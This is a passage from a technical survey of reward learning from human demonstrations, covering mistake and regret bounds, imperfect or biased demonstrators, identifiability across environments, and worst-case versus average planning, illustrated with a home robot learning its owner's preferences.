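| Gupta and colleagues, October 2026 | √d | td² + t²d |

The work in the last row grows with t because many updates can be active at once. A version that skips very small updates needs about d² log T operations per task on average and has almost the same regret bound. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a learner can achieve regret of order √d with work per task that doesn't depend on T.

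### The loss that no learner can avoid

No learner can guarantee a total loss of smaller order than √d. Suppose the adversary sets each entry of the hidden vector to 1/√d or −1/√d at random. In task i, it offers two options whose only nonzero entry is entry i, which is 1 in one option and −1 in the other. The learner cannot infer anything about this entry from earlier tasks, so it picks the worse option with probability 1/2 and then loses 2/√d. Its expected loss is therefore 1/√d per task, or √d after d tasks.

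Seeing the exact loss after each round would not help the learner much. Cai and colleagues proved that the best possible regret would then be exactly √d L if θ* can lie anywhere in a ball or a cube, so not seeing the losses raises it by at most a factor of 6.4.

The adversary's options have negative entries, so they aren't occupancy vectors. In the home, the adversary can instead set each place's reward to 1 or −1 at random and let the robot choose between staying at the dock and moving to that place permanently. Each wrong choice loses 1, so the robot loses d/2 on average over d tasks. Dewasurendra proves the same limit with a similar example.

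### What the limits mean for repeated tasks

If every entry of θ* lies between −1 and 1, then L is √d, and the limit of Gupta and colleagues becomes

total loss ≤ 2 × (51/8) × √d × √d = 12.75d

This is of the same order as d/2, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Two occupancy vectors are never more than √2 apart, so replacing the factor of 2 with √2 would lower the limit to about 9d.

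The limit holds with or without task rewards, because R_t cancels in the reduction. If the learner instead treated R_t as an extra coordinate, the same theorem would give a limit of about 18(d + 1) for task rewards between −1 and 1, and a higher limit for larger ones.

For the home robot, the bound on total loss, 12.75d, is about 38. In the hallway errand, a robot using this method could lose 0.05 at most 765 times, however long the errand continued. But the owner would have to demonstrate every day, even when the robot's plan was already good.

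A limit on the total loss also limits the number of mistakes. Each mistake loses more than ε, so there are at most 12.75d/ε of them. The table compares the limits for ten unknown rewards:

| Learner | Losses above 1 | Losses above 0.1 | Losses above 0.01 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid, demonstrations only after mistakes | 30 | 80 | 130 | No limit |
| Vote across all tolerances | 21 | 65 | 98 | 64 |
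| Updates that the learner can take back | 127 | 1,275 | 12,750 | 127.5 |

As a bound on the number of mistakes, 12.75d/ε is worse than the centroid bound for every ε, and the gap widens as ε shrinks because 1/ε grows much faster than log(1/ε). But it can be better than the ellipsoid bound, which grows with d². For ε = 0.1, it is better when there are at least 12 unknown rewards.

The total-loss limit also restricts how severe the losses can be. In the centroid row, each column requires a separate run in which the person applies that column's tolerance, and any number of smaller losses may go unnoticed. The other two rows cover all tolerances in a single run. The vote has the best numbers in the table, but running it for long with ten unknown rewards is infeasible.

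The method of Gupta and colleagues also works if the person demonstrates only after mistakes. The learner then skips all other tasks, and its losses from mistakes total at most 12.75d. Losses of ε or less can again continue forever.

The limit is lower for a person who cares about only a few things. Suppose a home has 100 places besides the dock, and all but four are worth the same to the owner as the dock. Then the length of θ* is at most 2 instead of 10. If the robot is given this bound, its limit falls from 1,275 to 255, even if it isn't told which four places matter.

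### Counting wrong choices without a tolerance

A learner with a finite total loss can still make wrong choices forever. It could lose 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and never lose more than 1 in total. Sakaue notes that the √d result does not limit the number of suboptimal recommendations.

The number of wrong choices is finite if the best option always beats the others by a fixed margin. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (September 2026) shows that options made of whole numbers within a fixed range always have such a margin, provided the person always has a single best option. There are then only finitely many possible differences between the best option and another one, and the hidden vector gives each of them a positive value. Some of these values may be tiny, but another vector ranks the best option first in every task by at least a margin γ,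 which depends only on d and the range of the options. The proof uses this vector to limit the number of wrong choices.

The margin shrinks exponentially as d grows, so the bound on the number of wrong choices grows exponentially. The bound on the total loss depends on the logarithm of the margin, so it grows only as d².

Occupancy vectors contain discounted shares, such as 0.1 and 0.9, so they usually don't meet the whole-number condition. Tasks with a fixed number of steps, no discounting and no chance events meet it, because the learner can count visits to each place. Suppose each of the home robot's tasks lasts four steps and has no errand. If θ* has a length of at most 1, the theorem limits the learner to about 114,000 wrong choices and a total loss of about 580. Gupta and colleagues' limit on total loss is about 88 for the same tasks, but it doesn't limit the number of wrong choices.

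Some kinds of options have a much larger margin. For example, if the person always picks a fixed number of items from a list, the limit on wrong choices is polynomial in d.

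## Sampled trajectories and imperfect demonstrators

The limits on the robot's mistakes and total loss assume that the person demonstrates whole policies without error. A real owner steers the robot through one run at a time and sometimes makes errors.

### Objecting to a single action

Amin and colleagues adapt their mistake-counting protocol to single runs. The robot carries out a trajectory instead of proposing a policy. The reward from one run depends partly on luck, so the person can't use it to judge the policy and judges each action instead. Let V*(s) be the best value that anyone can achieve from state s, and Q*(s, a) the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterward. The person objects if

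Q*(s, a) < V*(s) − ε

and then demonstrates an optimal trajectory of H steps, starting from the state where the robot went wrong.

Amin and colleagues give two reasons why the person would mislead the learner by starting the task again from the beginning. Suppose the robot starts in either the garden or the nursery, with equal probability, and the nursery door is locked. In one run it starts in the garden, moves to the hallway and stays there, for a value of 0.30. The owner objects, because staying in the garden is worth 0.85. If the owner restarted the task, they would get 0.85 from the garden but −0.60 from the locked nursery, for an average of 0.125. The robot's run would look better than the owner's, because the owner only objects to runs that begin in the garden. Also, half of the restarted runs would take place in the nursery and show nothing about what to do in the garden.

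Demonstrating from the problematic state s avoids both problems and lets the learner reuse the earlier theory. If the robot's policy π takes the bad action a in s, then

V^π(s) ≤ Q*(s, a) < V*(s) − ε

The policy therefore loses more than ε in a task that starts in s, so it counts as a mistake under the original definition. The robot's behavior affects which state s is, but the limit on mistakes holds even if an adversary chooses the starting state.

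The reverse is not true, because a bad policy may contain no single bad action. Moving from the garden to the hallway for one step loses only 0.1 × (0.85 − 0.30) = 0.055, and so does each further step in the hallway. An owner with a tolerance of 0.1 would never object, although the policy loses 0.55. Amin and colleagues note that averaging these per-step losses over the policy's state occupancy gives the policy's loss. But since their values include the factor 1 − γ, the average must also be divided by 1 − γ, which multiplies it by ten in the home. To keep a policy's loss below ε, the person must object to any single action that loses more than (1 − γ)ε. The examples for this protocol use a tolerance of 0.05 per action.

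### Learning from batches of mistakes

If chance affects where the robot goes, one demonstration may be unrepresentative, and a cut based on it could remove θ*. The learner therefore collects n mistakes before each update:

1. Keep the center c of the ellipsoid fixed, and plan every task with c + R_t.
2. After mistake number i, calculate the occupancy z_i of the learner's own policy from the problematic state. Record the discounted shares of time ẑ_i in the person's demonstration.
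3. After n mistakes, keep the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c) · (Σ ẑ_i − Σ z_i) ≥ 0.
4. Replace this half with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, and start a new batch.

The mistakes in a batch can come from different tasks. If z*_i is the exact occupancy of the person's policy, every mistake satisfies (θ* − c) · (z*_i − z_i) > ε whatever the task reward was, so the average over the batch satisfies it too.

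The recorded shares differ from the exact ones because the demonstration stops after H steps and because of chance. Setting H to ln(12/ε)/(1 − γ), rounded up, keeps the error from stopping early below ε/3, which takes 55 steps in the home. A large enough batch keeps the error from chance below ε/3 as well. The average then still exceeds ε/3, so no cut removes a reward that is within ε/6 of θ* in every entry. The volume argument from the original protocol limits the number of updates to 2d(d + 1) ln(12√d/ε).

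Theorem 5 of Amin and colleagues multiplies this number by the batch size to bound the number of mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner makes at most on the order of d²/ε² mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors. With whole policies, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. It grows faster here because the learner doesn't change its estimate within a batch, so it can repeat the same mistake n times.

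### The batch size in Theorem 5

The theorem sets the batch size to roughly ln(2/δ′)/(32ε²), where δ′ is the failure probability allowed for each batch. The proof needs a much larger batch.

No entry of θ* − c exceeds 2 in absolute value, and the entries of two occupancy vectors differ by at most 2 in total. One demonstration can therefore change the accumulated chance error by at most 4. Azuma's inequality, a standard bound on sums of such errors, says that with probability at least 1 − δ′, the total over a batch is at most 4√(2n ln(2/δ′)). The proof needs this to be at most nε/3, which means

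n ≥ 288 ln(2/δ′) / ε²

The proof requires a constant of 288, which is 9,216 times the printed one. For the home, d is 4 because the theorem counts all four places. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the printed formula gives a batch of 114 mistakes, but the proof requires about 1.06 million. A sharper form of Azuma's inequality would lower the constant to 72, still 2,304 times the printed one. The order d²/ε² remains correct, but the proof gives no guarantee for the printed batch size.

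These numbers are for environments with a lot of randomness. In the home, every move succeeds, so a demonstration has no random error and the learner can update after every mistake. The limit is then 246 mistakes, compared with 203 for whole policies. Cutting through the centroid instead of using an ellipsoid would lower the limit to 47.

### One wrong demonstration

All these guarantees still require correct demonstrations. Suppose the garden is locked, there is no errand, and a distracted owner leaves the robot at the dock. The robot infers that the hallway is worth at most 0 and permanently removes the true value, 0.30, from the consistent set.

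Later demonstrations may reveal an error. If the owner then locks the nursery too and correctly chooses the hallway, the only rewards that still fit value the hallway at exactly 0. If the owner also keeps the robot in the hallway during an errand that subtracts 0.20 from the hallway's reward, the hallway must be worth at least 0.20, and no reward fits all three demonstrations. The robot can then tell that at least one demonstration was wrong, but not which.

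### Comparing the learner with the person's own choices

If the person's choices may be arbitrarily bad, no learner can be sure of doing well. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* gives the example of a person who picks the zero vector every time, which reveals nothing about the hidden reward. The paper therefore compares the learner with what the person actually did instead of the best option. Let D_T be the person's own total loss over T tasks. For vectors of bounded length, the learner's total loss relative to the person is at most of order

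d log T + √(D_T · d log T)

The learner does not need to know D_T. The square root matters when the owner keeps making small errors. If the owner loses 0.01 in every task, D_T grows in proportion to T, and a bound proportional to D_T would allow the robot to stay worse than the owner by a fixed average amount per task forever. With the square root, the robot's average shortfall relative to the owner shrinks toward zero.

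To see where the square root comes from, let r_t = (θ* − p_t) · (x_t − x̂_t), where p_t is the learner's estimate, x_t the person's choice and x̂_t the learner's. With a perfect person, r_t lies between 0 and some maximum B, so r_t² ≤ B r_t. With an imperfect person, r_t can be negative, but never by more than the person's own loss in that task. This gives

r_t² ≤ B r_t + 2B × (the person's loss in task t)

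The paper uses MetaGrad, an existing method that runs about log T copies of an algorithm with different step sizes and combines their estimates. Its guarantee limits Σ r_t to about √(d log T · Σ r_t²). Substituting the inequality into this guarantee and solving for Σ r_t gives the bound.

In November 2026, Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, removed the dependence on T. If the hidden vector has length at most 1, the total loss relative to the person is at most of order

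√d + d^(1/4) · √D_T

The method extends the updates of Gupta and colleagues, which the learner undoes once its estimate has moved far enough. It runs several copies that tolerate different amounts of error, adds new copies in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and mixes their estimates. With ten unknown entries and an owner who loses 0.01 in each of a million tasks (10,000 in total), the 2025 bound on the robot's additional loss is about 1,300 and the new bound is about 180, ignoring constant factors. For rewards between −1 and 1, the new bound becomes d + √(d · D_T), again ignoring constants.

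The learner's loss relative to the best option is the person's own loss, D_T, plus the learner's loss relative to the person. Since √(√d · D_T) is at most the average of √d and D_T, the sum is at most of order √d + D_T. A learner that copies a careless person's values can therefore lose a lot, but only about as much as the person does.

### Demonstrations that only improve on the robot

The guarantee of Cai and colleagues and the limit of Gupta and colleagues both hold for an imperfect person, as long as the person's choice in each task is at least as good as the learner's recommendation. The loss relative to the person is then never negative, which is all that the proof of the limit uses.

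Suppose the robot proposes staying at the dock, and the owner shows it the hallway because walking to the garden is too much trouble. The hallway is worse than the garden but better than the dock, so the robot still learns something true. The condition gets harder to meet as the robot improves. Once the robot proposes the garden, a demonstration of the hallway violates the condition and may push the estimate in the wrong direction. An owner who accepts any proposal they can't improve on would avoid this. The guarantee then limits how far the robot falls short of the owner's demonstrations, which may be worse than the best policy.

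### A limited number of wrong choices

Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, study a person who usually acts optimally but may make up to C arbitrarily bad choices. The person chooses from a set of whole-number lists that has an exchange property, such as all ways to pick three items out of ten. Whenever the person could have swapped item i for item j but did not, the learner records that i is worth more than j.

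In one of their examples, the true order of three items is 1, 2, 3. A bad choice makes the learner record that item 3 beats item 2. This does no harm in the next task, where the choice is between items 1 and 2. Later, a correct choice shows that item 2 beats item 3. The two records form a cycle, which correct choices can't produce if all items have different values, so the learner deletes its records and starts again. Each restart requires at least one bad choice, and the learner loses at most on the order of d log d between restarts. Its total loss is therefore at most on the order of (C + 1) d log d, and the learner doesn't need C as an input.

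The home fits this setting only if each option is to spend the whole task in one room and there are no errands. An errand's reward can reverse the order of two rooms, so records from different tasks would form cycles even if the owner never made an error.

Restarting also works for the centroid learner, which allows errands and discounting. With ten unknown rewards and ε = 0.1, that learner makes at most 80 mistakes if all answers are correct. If the person rejects an 81st proposal, at least one of the 81 answers must have been wrong, so the learner can restart from the full cube of candidates. With C wrong answers, the learner restarts at most C times, and the person rejects at most 81C + 80 proposals. Ten wrong answers therefore raise the limit from 80 to 890. The learner has to know ε to determine when to restart.

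### Errors at a constant rate

The number of wrong answers from someone who errs at a constant rate grows without limit. Sakaue covers this case for contextual search, where the learner is told only whether its guess was too high or too low. If each answer is correct with probability at least (1 + κ)/2, the expected total error of all guesses is at most of order √d/κ², even if the questions never end. For a person who is right 75% of the time, κ is 0.5, so the bound is four times as high as for a person who is always right.

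The stay-or-go tasks that a learner can set for itself are questions of this kind, with −R_t(s) as the guess. But real people are least reliable when they are nearly indifferent between two options, so κ would approach zero as the guesses become accurate.

Softmax demonstrators do have this kind of uncertainty near indifference, but the learner has to know how noisy they are. Villin and colleagues examine what happens if it assumes the wrong noise level. Since λ sets the scale of the reward, a learner that assumes λ′ instead of the true λ infers the reward (λ′/λ) θ*. The loss from this is at most

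(λ′/λ − 1)² × S

where S is the largest sensitivity of behavior to the reward, measured in the direction of θ* over all environments on the list. Overestimating λ by 10% thus costs at most 0.01 S, and overestimating it by 20% at most 0.04 S. No number of demonstrations in these environments removes this error. The analysis covers any demonstrator whose behavior matches a slightly different reward, and the learner then does about as well as the demonstrator.

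Known task rewards can remove it, though Villin and colleagues don't use them. In the two-place home, the owner heads for the hallway with probability 0.937, so the log odds are 2.7. An errand that adds 0.10 for each step that begins in the hallway raises the value of heading there by 0.09 and the log odds to 3.6. Dividing 0.09 by the 0.9 increase in log odds gives λ = 0.1. This calculation assumes that the owner weighs the errand exactly like their own preferences and is equally noisy in both tasks.

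### Errors that look like preferences

Random errors average out over many demonstrations, but systematic ones don't. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that inverse reinforcement learning treats behavior as optimal apart from noise, while a large literature documents how people deviate from expected utility theory.

Suppose the owner keeps the robot out of the nursery because they wrongly believe that its wheels scratch the floor there. They would value the nursery at 0.20 if they knew the truth, but their choices are optimal for a value of −0.60 in every environment and with every errand. A learner that picks its own tasks will find −0.60 to any desired precision, and more tasks will only strengthen the evidence for a value that results from the owner's mistake.

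More tasks do help if the error doesn't act like a fixed change in the reward. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but the owner plans as if it were 0.5. The stay-or-go tasks still give the right rewards, because the discount factor doesn't affect the choice there. Now suppose the only way from the hallway to the garden leads through the nursery. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to the garden is worth 0.1 × (−0.60) + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.705, so the robot expects the owner to choose it over staying in the hallway for 0.30. With the owner's 0.5, it is worth only 0.5 × (−0.60) + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.125, so the owner keeps the robot in the hallway. This contradicts what the robot learned from the stay-or-go tasks, so it can tell that its model is wrong.

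If the robot considers other discount factors, it can find the one the owner uses. By varying an errand in the hallway, it discovers that the owner leaves once the errand subtracts more than 0.175. The trip to the garden must then be worth 0.30 − 0.175 = 0.125, which is true only for a discount factor of 0.5. But the robot still can't tell whether the owner is short-sighted by mistake or really cares that much about the next few minutes. It should plan with a discount factor of 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

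Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this problem is general. They describe behavior as the result of a planner turning a reward into actions. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behavior in every environment. For example, a person who always maximizes a reward acts exactly like one who always minimizes its negative. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong pairs are about as simple as the right one.

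Known task rewards rule out this particular example, since a person who minimized everything would also do every errand as badly as possible. But they don't rule out a person who does errands properly while working against their own concerns, θ. Such a person maximizes R_t − θ, and if θ = −θ*, they act like the robot's owner in every possible task. This explanation is implausible, but rejecting it requires an assumption about people. The theorems that identify θ* make that assumption by assuming that the person maximizes θ* + R_t.

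*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, works out how far behavior can depart from the standard models before a learner draws wrong conclusions about the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that even slight departures can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), however, cites several studies in which learning how a person falls short of optimal behavior improved the inferred reward.

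### Rewards and people that change

The same paper notes that those studies assume a fixed policy, whereas a person may still be learning how to act well. Someone who is still learning gives worse demonstrations early on than later, even if their reward never changes. The bounds based on D_T cover this case. If the person's total loss grows like √T while they learn, Sakaue's new bound on the robot's additional loss grows only like T^(1/4).

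It is harder if θ* itself changes, because all the proofs follow a single hidden reward through every task. The centroid learner has some room for this. No cut removes a reward that is within ε/2 of the person's current reward in every entry. If every entry of θ* always stays within ε/4 of its starting value, no cut removes a reward within ε/4 of the starting point either. The limit then becomes

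M ≤ d ln(8/ε) / 0.459

With ten unknown rewards and ε = 0.1, if no entry moves by more than 0.025, the learner makes at most 95 mistakes instead of 80. If the changes are larger but sudden, the learner can restart after every 81st rejection, as it does for wrong answers. It then makes at most 81S + 80 mistakes over S changes. If the reward keeps drifting, no fixed limit on mistakes holds.

The intrinsic reward may also depend on the task. Suppose the owner minds the robot being in the nursery, but only at nap time. If the robot knows when nap time is, it can treat each place at nap time as a separate state. The number of unknown rewards then rises from three to six, and the centroid limit for ε = 0.1 rises from 24 mistakes to 48. The 2017 model of human motion with an inherent reward is based on a weaker assumption, that each task's reward varies randomly around a shared one. If the hidden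 rewards of different tasks had nothing in common, demonstrations in one task would not help the robot learn the reward in another.

In practice, the robot may not know which of these cases it faces. If the owner avoids the nursery on Monday and sends the robot there on Tuesday, the owner may have made an error, changed their mind or responded to something missing from the robot's model. The robot should discount one of the demonstrations in the first case, forget the older one in the second, and add a state to its model in the third.

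## What remains unknown when the learner does not control the tasks

Even if the owner never errs or changes their mind, the robot may not learn what they want, because the tasks that would reveal it may never come up. The limits on the robot's mistakes and total loss still hold, but it can stay within them while knowing almost nothing about most of the hidden reward θ*.

### Few mistakes, little knowledge

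Suppose nature locks the nursery and the garden and sets a different errand in the dock and the hallway every day. The robot uses the centroid method with a tolerance of 0.1 and starts by estimating 0 for every place. The first errand subtracts 0.10 from the hallway's reward. The robot stays at the dock, although the owner's total for the hallway is 0.20. This mistake shows that the hallway's reward is positive, so the robot raises its estimate to 0.50. The next errand subtracts 0.45, and the robot goes to the hallway, although the owner's total there is −0.15. The robot then keeps only the values from 0 to 0.50 and estimates 0.25.

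This estimate is off by 0.05, so the robot can't make another mistake on errands in these two places. With any other owner, it would make at most four mistakes, because four halvings leave an error of at most 0.0625. But the nursery's reward could still be anything from −1 to 1, and the robot still estimates it as 0.

One day the owner unlocks both doors, adds a door between the dock and the nursery, and asks the robot to make deliveries. The robot goes from the dock to the garden through either the hallway or the nursery, and a ramp takes it back to the dock for the next delivery. The nursery is a shortcut that saves battery, so the task reward is 0.40 there and 0 elsewhere. Each loop takes three steps, and the room the robot passes through has a state occupancy of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9³) = 0.369.

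The robot estimates a total of 0.40 for the nursery and 0.25 for the hallway, so it takes the shortcut. The owner's totals are −0.20 and 0.30, so the robot loses 0.369 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the owner valued the nursery at −1, the robot would have seen the same behavior until that day, made the same choice and lost 0.33.

After this mistake, the owner demonstrates the hallway route, which shows that the nursery's reward is at least 0.40 below the hallway's.

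### When no task could cause a mistake

Amin and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that if no possible task could cause the learner to make another mistake, every entry of its estimate c is within ε of the corresponding entry of θ*.

To prove this, suppose some entry is off by more than ε. Nature can set the task reward to −c and let the learner choose between the reference state and the place with the wrong entry. The learner's total is 0 for both, so it may choose either. The person's total for the place is θ* − c, which is more than ε away from 0, so one of the choices is a mistake. In the home example, the robot would have to choose between staying permanently at the dock or in the nursery. It would rate the two equally, but going to the nursery would lose 0.60.

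The proof allows ties to be broken in the worst way, but nature can force a loss without this. If nature adds 0.01 to the nursery's task reward, the robot strictly prefers the nursery and loses 0.59.

The converse requires a smaller error. If every entry's error is at most ε/2, no task can cause a mistake, but errors between ε/2 and ε still can. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.08 too high for the hallway and 0.08 too low for the nursery. A choice between the two can then lose almost 0.16, which is more than ε.

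As Amin and colleagues point out, the learner can't make the condition of Proposition 2 hold, because nature picks the tasks. It usually can't verify the condition from its record either. A thousand accepted proposals may mean that the estimate is good or that no task tested the nursery's reward. Even in the dock and the hallway, the robot doesn't know that it has made its last mistake. The values it has kept include 0.45, and if that were the hallway's reward, an estimate of 0.25 could still lead to a loss of 0.2. The robot could be certain only if the region of rewards it has kept were small enough, and only suitable tasks can shrink that region.

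The owner could stop checking the robot's proposals once the robot had identified θ*, but without a way to verify that it has, the owner has to keep checking.

### A fixed environment with any errand

Amin and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, in which the environment is fixed but the learner chooses the task rewards.

Let x₁, …, x_K be the occupancy vectors of the environment's policies. If a vector v has the same dot product with all of them, adding v to the reward never changes behavior, so the learner cannot identify that part of θ* from any errand. When the garden is locked, its entry is 0 in every occupancy vector, so the learner cannot determine its reward. The learner also cannot detect potential shaping, because it changes every policy's value by the same amount.

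For everything else, the learner sets the task reward to R_t = −c_t, where c_t is its current estimate. Every policy then has a value of 0 under that estimate. The person's total reward is θ* − c_t, which is the learner's error, so the person's choice depends only on that error. The parallel binary search used the same idea.

All policies now look equally good to the learner, so it can propose any of them. If it proposes the worst one and loses more than ε, the demonstration gives it a new cut. The mistake bound limits how often this can happen, so eventually no two policies differ in value by more than ε under θ* − c_t.

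How much this reveals about θ* depends on how varied the policies are. Amin and colleagues write the occupancy vectors as the columns of a matrix X with d rows and subtract the average column from each. They measure the variation by spread(X), the d-th largest singular value of the result. For any unit vector u, the squared deviations of u · x from their average, summed over the columns x of X, are at least spread(X)². The spread is therefore small if the policies hardly differ in some direction.

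Let y = θ* − c_t. The average squared difference between y · x for two policies is 2/(K − 1) times the sum of the squared deviations. The largest difference can't be smaller than this average allows, so

largest difference ≥ spread(X) · ‖y‖ · √(2 / (K − 1))

Once the largest difference is at most ε, every entry of the estimate satisfies

error ≤ ε · √((K − 1)/2) / spread(X)

This is the bound in Theorem 4, which promises it after O(d² log(d/ε)) tasks if the spread is positive.

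Suppose the garden is locked and the dock opens directly onto both the hallway and the nursery. The robot can settle in any of the three places, which gives the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In a second home, the nursery door is so stiff that the best the robot can manage is to spend 1% of the discounted time in the nursery and the rest at the dock:

| Occupancy vectors | Spread | Bound in Theorem 4 | Largest error that could remain |
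|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0.577 | 1.73ε | ε |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0.01) | 0.0071 | 141ε | 100ε |

The last column comes from checking each pair of policies directly. In the second home, an error of 1 in the nursery's reward changes the value of a policy by at most 0.01. With ε at 0.1, the bound is 14, although the learner already knows that the reward lies between −1 and 1. For the learner to find the nursery's reward to within 0.1, the owner would have to notice losses as small as 0.001.

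The theorem holds for any selection of columns, so the learner can use a few that differ a lot. This keeps the factor √(K − 1) small even in a large home, which has an enormous number of policies. In the original home with all doors open, using all seven different occupancy vectors gives a bound of 3.14ε. Using only the four from policies that each settle in one place gives 2.46ε.

### Breaking the ties

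Theorem 4 guarantees only that some sequence of task rewards and tie-breaking choices leads to the stated accuracy. In the proof, the learner always proposes the worst of the tied policies, but which one is worst depends on θ*, which the learner doesn't know. If it happens to propose a good policy, the owner accepts it, and the learner gains no information it can use for a cut.

The learner can get around this by proposing each selected policy in turn while keeping the task reward at −c_t. A mistaken proposal leads to a new cut. If the owner accepts all the proposals, no two of these policies differ by more than ε, which confirms that the error bound holds. With four policies and the centroid method's limit of 24 mistakes, the home robot needs at most 4 × 25 = 100 tasks. Choosing the errands thus lets the robot confirm the bound, which it could not do with nature's tasks, but the owner has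 to judge many proposals that the robot makes only as tests.

### What the available environments leave uncovered

With a list of environments, the learner can combine what each one reveals, but there may still be directions that none of them covers. Theorem 3.7 of Villin and colleagues shows what this costs when the learner later acts in an environment E that is not on the list. Under the same conditions as their bound for listed environments, the loss in E is, with high probability, at most of order

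d_U · d_eff / (nm) + g⊥(E) · B²

Apart from logarithmic factors, the first term is the bound for listed environments, and it shrinks as the number of trajectories nm grows. In the second term, B is the greatest length θ* can have. The factor g⊥(E) is the largest sensitivity of behavior in E to a length-1 reward change that no listed environment reveals.

Villin and colleagues call the second term a transfer bias. More demonstrations on the same list can't reduce it, however well the learner chooses them. It disappears if the list covers every direction that matters in E. Otherwise, someone has to add an environment to the list. The bias explains why, in their experiments, learners that saw only one environment stopped improving when the environments on the list were very different.

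This can be a serious problem in the two-place home. If the actions always work, demonstrations reveal only that b + 0.9k = 0.27, where b is the extra reward for choosing to head for the hallway and k is the extra reward for being there. A learner that picks the shortest reward vector that fits, with b = 0.149 and k = 0.134, predicts the owner's behavior perfectly as long as the controls work.

Suppose the controls are reversed, so that heading for the hallway takes the robot to the dock. The log odds of heading for the hallway become (b − 0.9k)/λ. The owner, who only cares about being in the hallway, would choose that action 6% of the time, but the learner chooses it 57% of the time. No further demonstrations with working controls will change this, but a few with the reversed controls would correct it.

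### How different the environments have to be

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the angles between two environments' unidentifiable reward changes to derive explicit guarantees. Suppose a reward explains the behavior in both environments well enough that each demonstrator loses at most ε̂ under it. Let α be the smallest of the angles. Theorem 3.10 then bounds the loss under any other transition rules by a constant times

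ε̂ / sin²(α/2)

This is because the data from each environment confine the reward to a narrow band around θ*, and two nearly parallel bands overlap in a long, thin region.

Theorem 3.11 applies to a learner that has seen only one environment. Let β be the largest angle between the reward changes that are unidentifiable in that environment and those that are unidentifiable in a new one, and let D be the largest distance between two candidate rewards. The loss in the new environment is at most the larger of two terms, one proportional to ε̂ and the other to D² sin²β. As with the transfer bias, more data can reduce only ε̂.

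In the two-place home, each environment leaves a single line of combinations of b and k undetermined, so α and β are the same angle. The table compares the environment where the actions always work with three others:

| Other environment | Angle | 1/sin²(α/2), when learning from both | sin²β, when learning only from the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels slip 1% of the time | 0.6° | 40,000 | 0.0001 |
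| Wheels slip 25% of the time | 18° | 42 | 0.09 |
| Controls reversed | 84° | 2.2 | 0.99 |

A robot trained with perfect wheels can work safely with wheels that slip 1% of the time, but demonstrations with the slipping wheels hardly help it work anywhere else. A second environment with reversed controls is the most informative, but also the most dangerous to enter unprepared.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-environment result in a simulated grid with wind. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The learner then had to act in a south wind, and in still air with the actions swapped. When stronger winds made the angle larger, the learned reward was closer to the true one and worked better in both new environments.

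Their conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and the constants are very large. For a demonstrator who maximizes reward plus λ times entropy, the bound contains the factor exp(2R / ((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest possible size of a reward. In the two-place home, even if the learner knew that no reward exceeded 0.30, this factor would be e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, so the angle is more useful for comparing environments than for calculating a guaranteed limit on the loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain when the demonstrator is a perfect optimizer, unless the learner can restrict the form of the reward, for example by assuming that it depends only on the state.

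### Acting for the worst case

A robot can't always wait for a more informative task. When it first gets the delivery errand, it has to choose a route although the nursery's reward could be anything from −1 to 1. Many methods simply pick one reward from the consistent set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this offers no guarantee and no estimate of the possible loss. They propose the choice x that achieves

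min over x of max over consistent θ of loss(θ, x)

The value of this expression is the smallest loss the learner can guarantee not to exceed. The paper calls this value the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. Evidence that is sufficient for one task can be useless for another.

For the delivery errand, the robot has kept hallway values from 0 to 0.50 and nursery values from −1 to 1. It may also choose a route at random each time it leaves the dock:

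| Route | Worst possible loss | Average loss if all kept rewards are equally likely | Loss for this owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the nursery | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Always the hallway | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Nursery 56% of the time | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The mixed route has the smallest worst-case loss, 0.23, because it balances the two extreme cases, in which the owner either hates or loves having the robot in the nursery. That loss is still more than twice the tolerance, so the evidence is too weak for this errand. The robot can work this out before it leaves the dock, and it should ask for a demonstration first if it can.

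Lazzati and Metelli built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the simpler problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that the consistent set allows and returns the midpoint. In their example, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to three kinds of objects on a road and gives the learner six pieces of feedback. The true difference between two policies was 0.39, but the feedback allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.20, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary consistent reward could have doubled the worst error to 1.64.

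If the learner has to return a reward, the one with the smallest worst-case error may lie outside the consistent set. In that case it can't be the true reward, but it's a good compromise between the candidates.

### Acting on the average

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note that worst-case policies can be too cautious and are generally hard to compute. Their method instead minimizes the average loss over the consistent set, which requires only planning with the average reward. In the delivery errand, the resulting policy always takes the shortcut.

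The average depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that weighting all rewards in a cube equally favors some policies over others. In the home with all doors open, for example, the owner's policy is one of 32 but is optimal for 27% of the rewards in the cube. They construct a different set of rewards in which every deterministic policy is optimal for the same volume.

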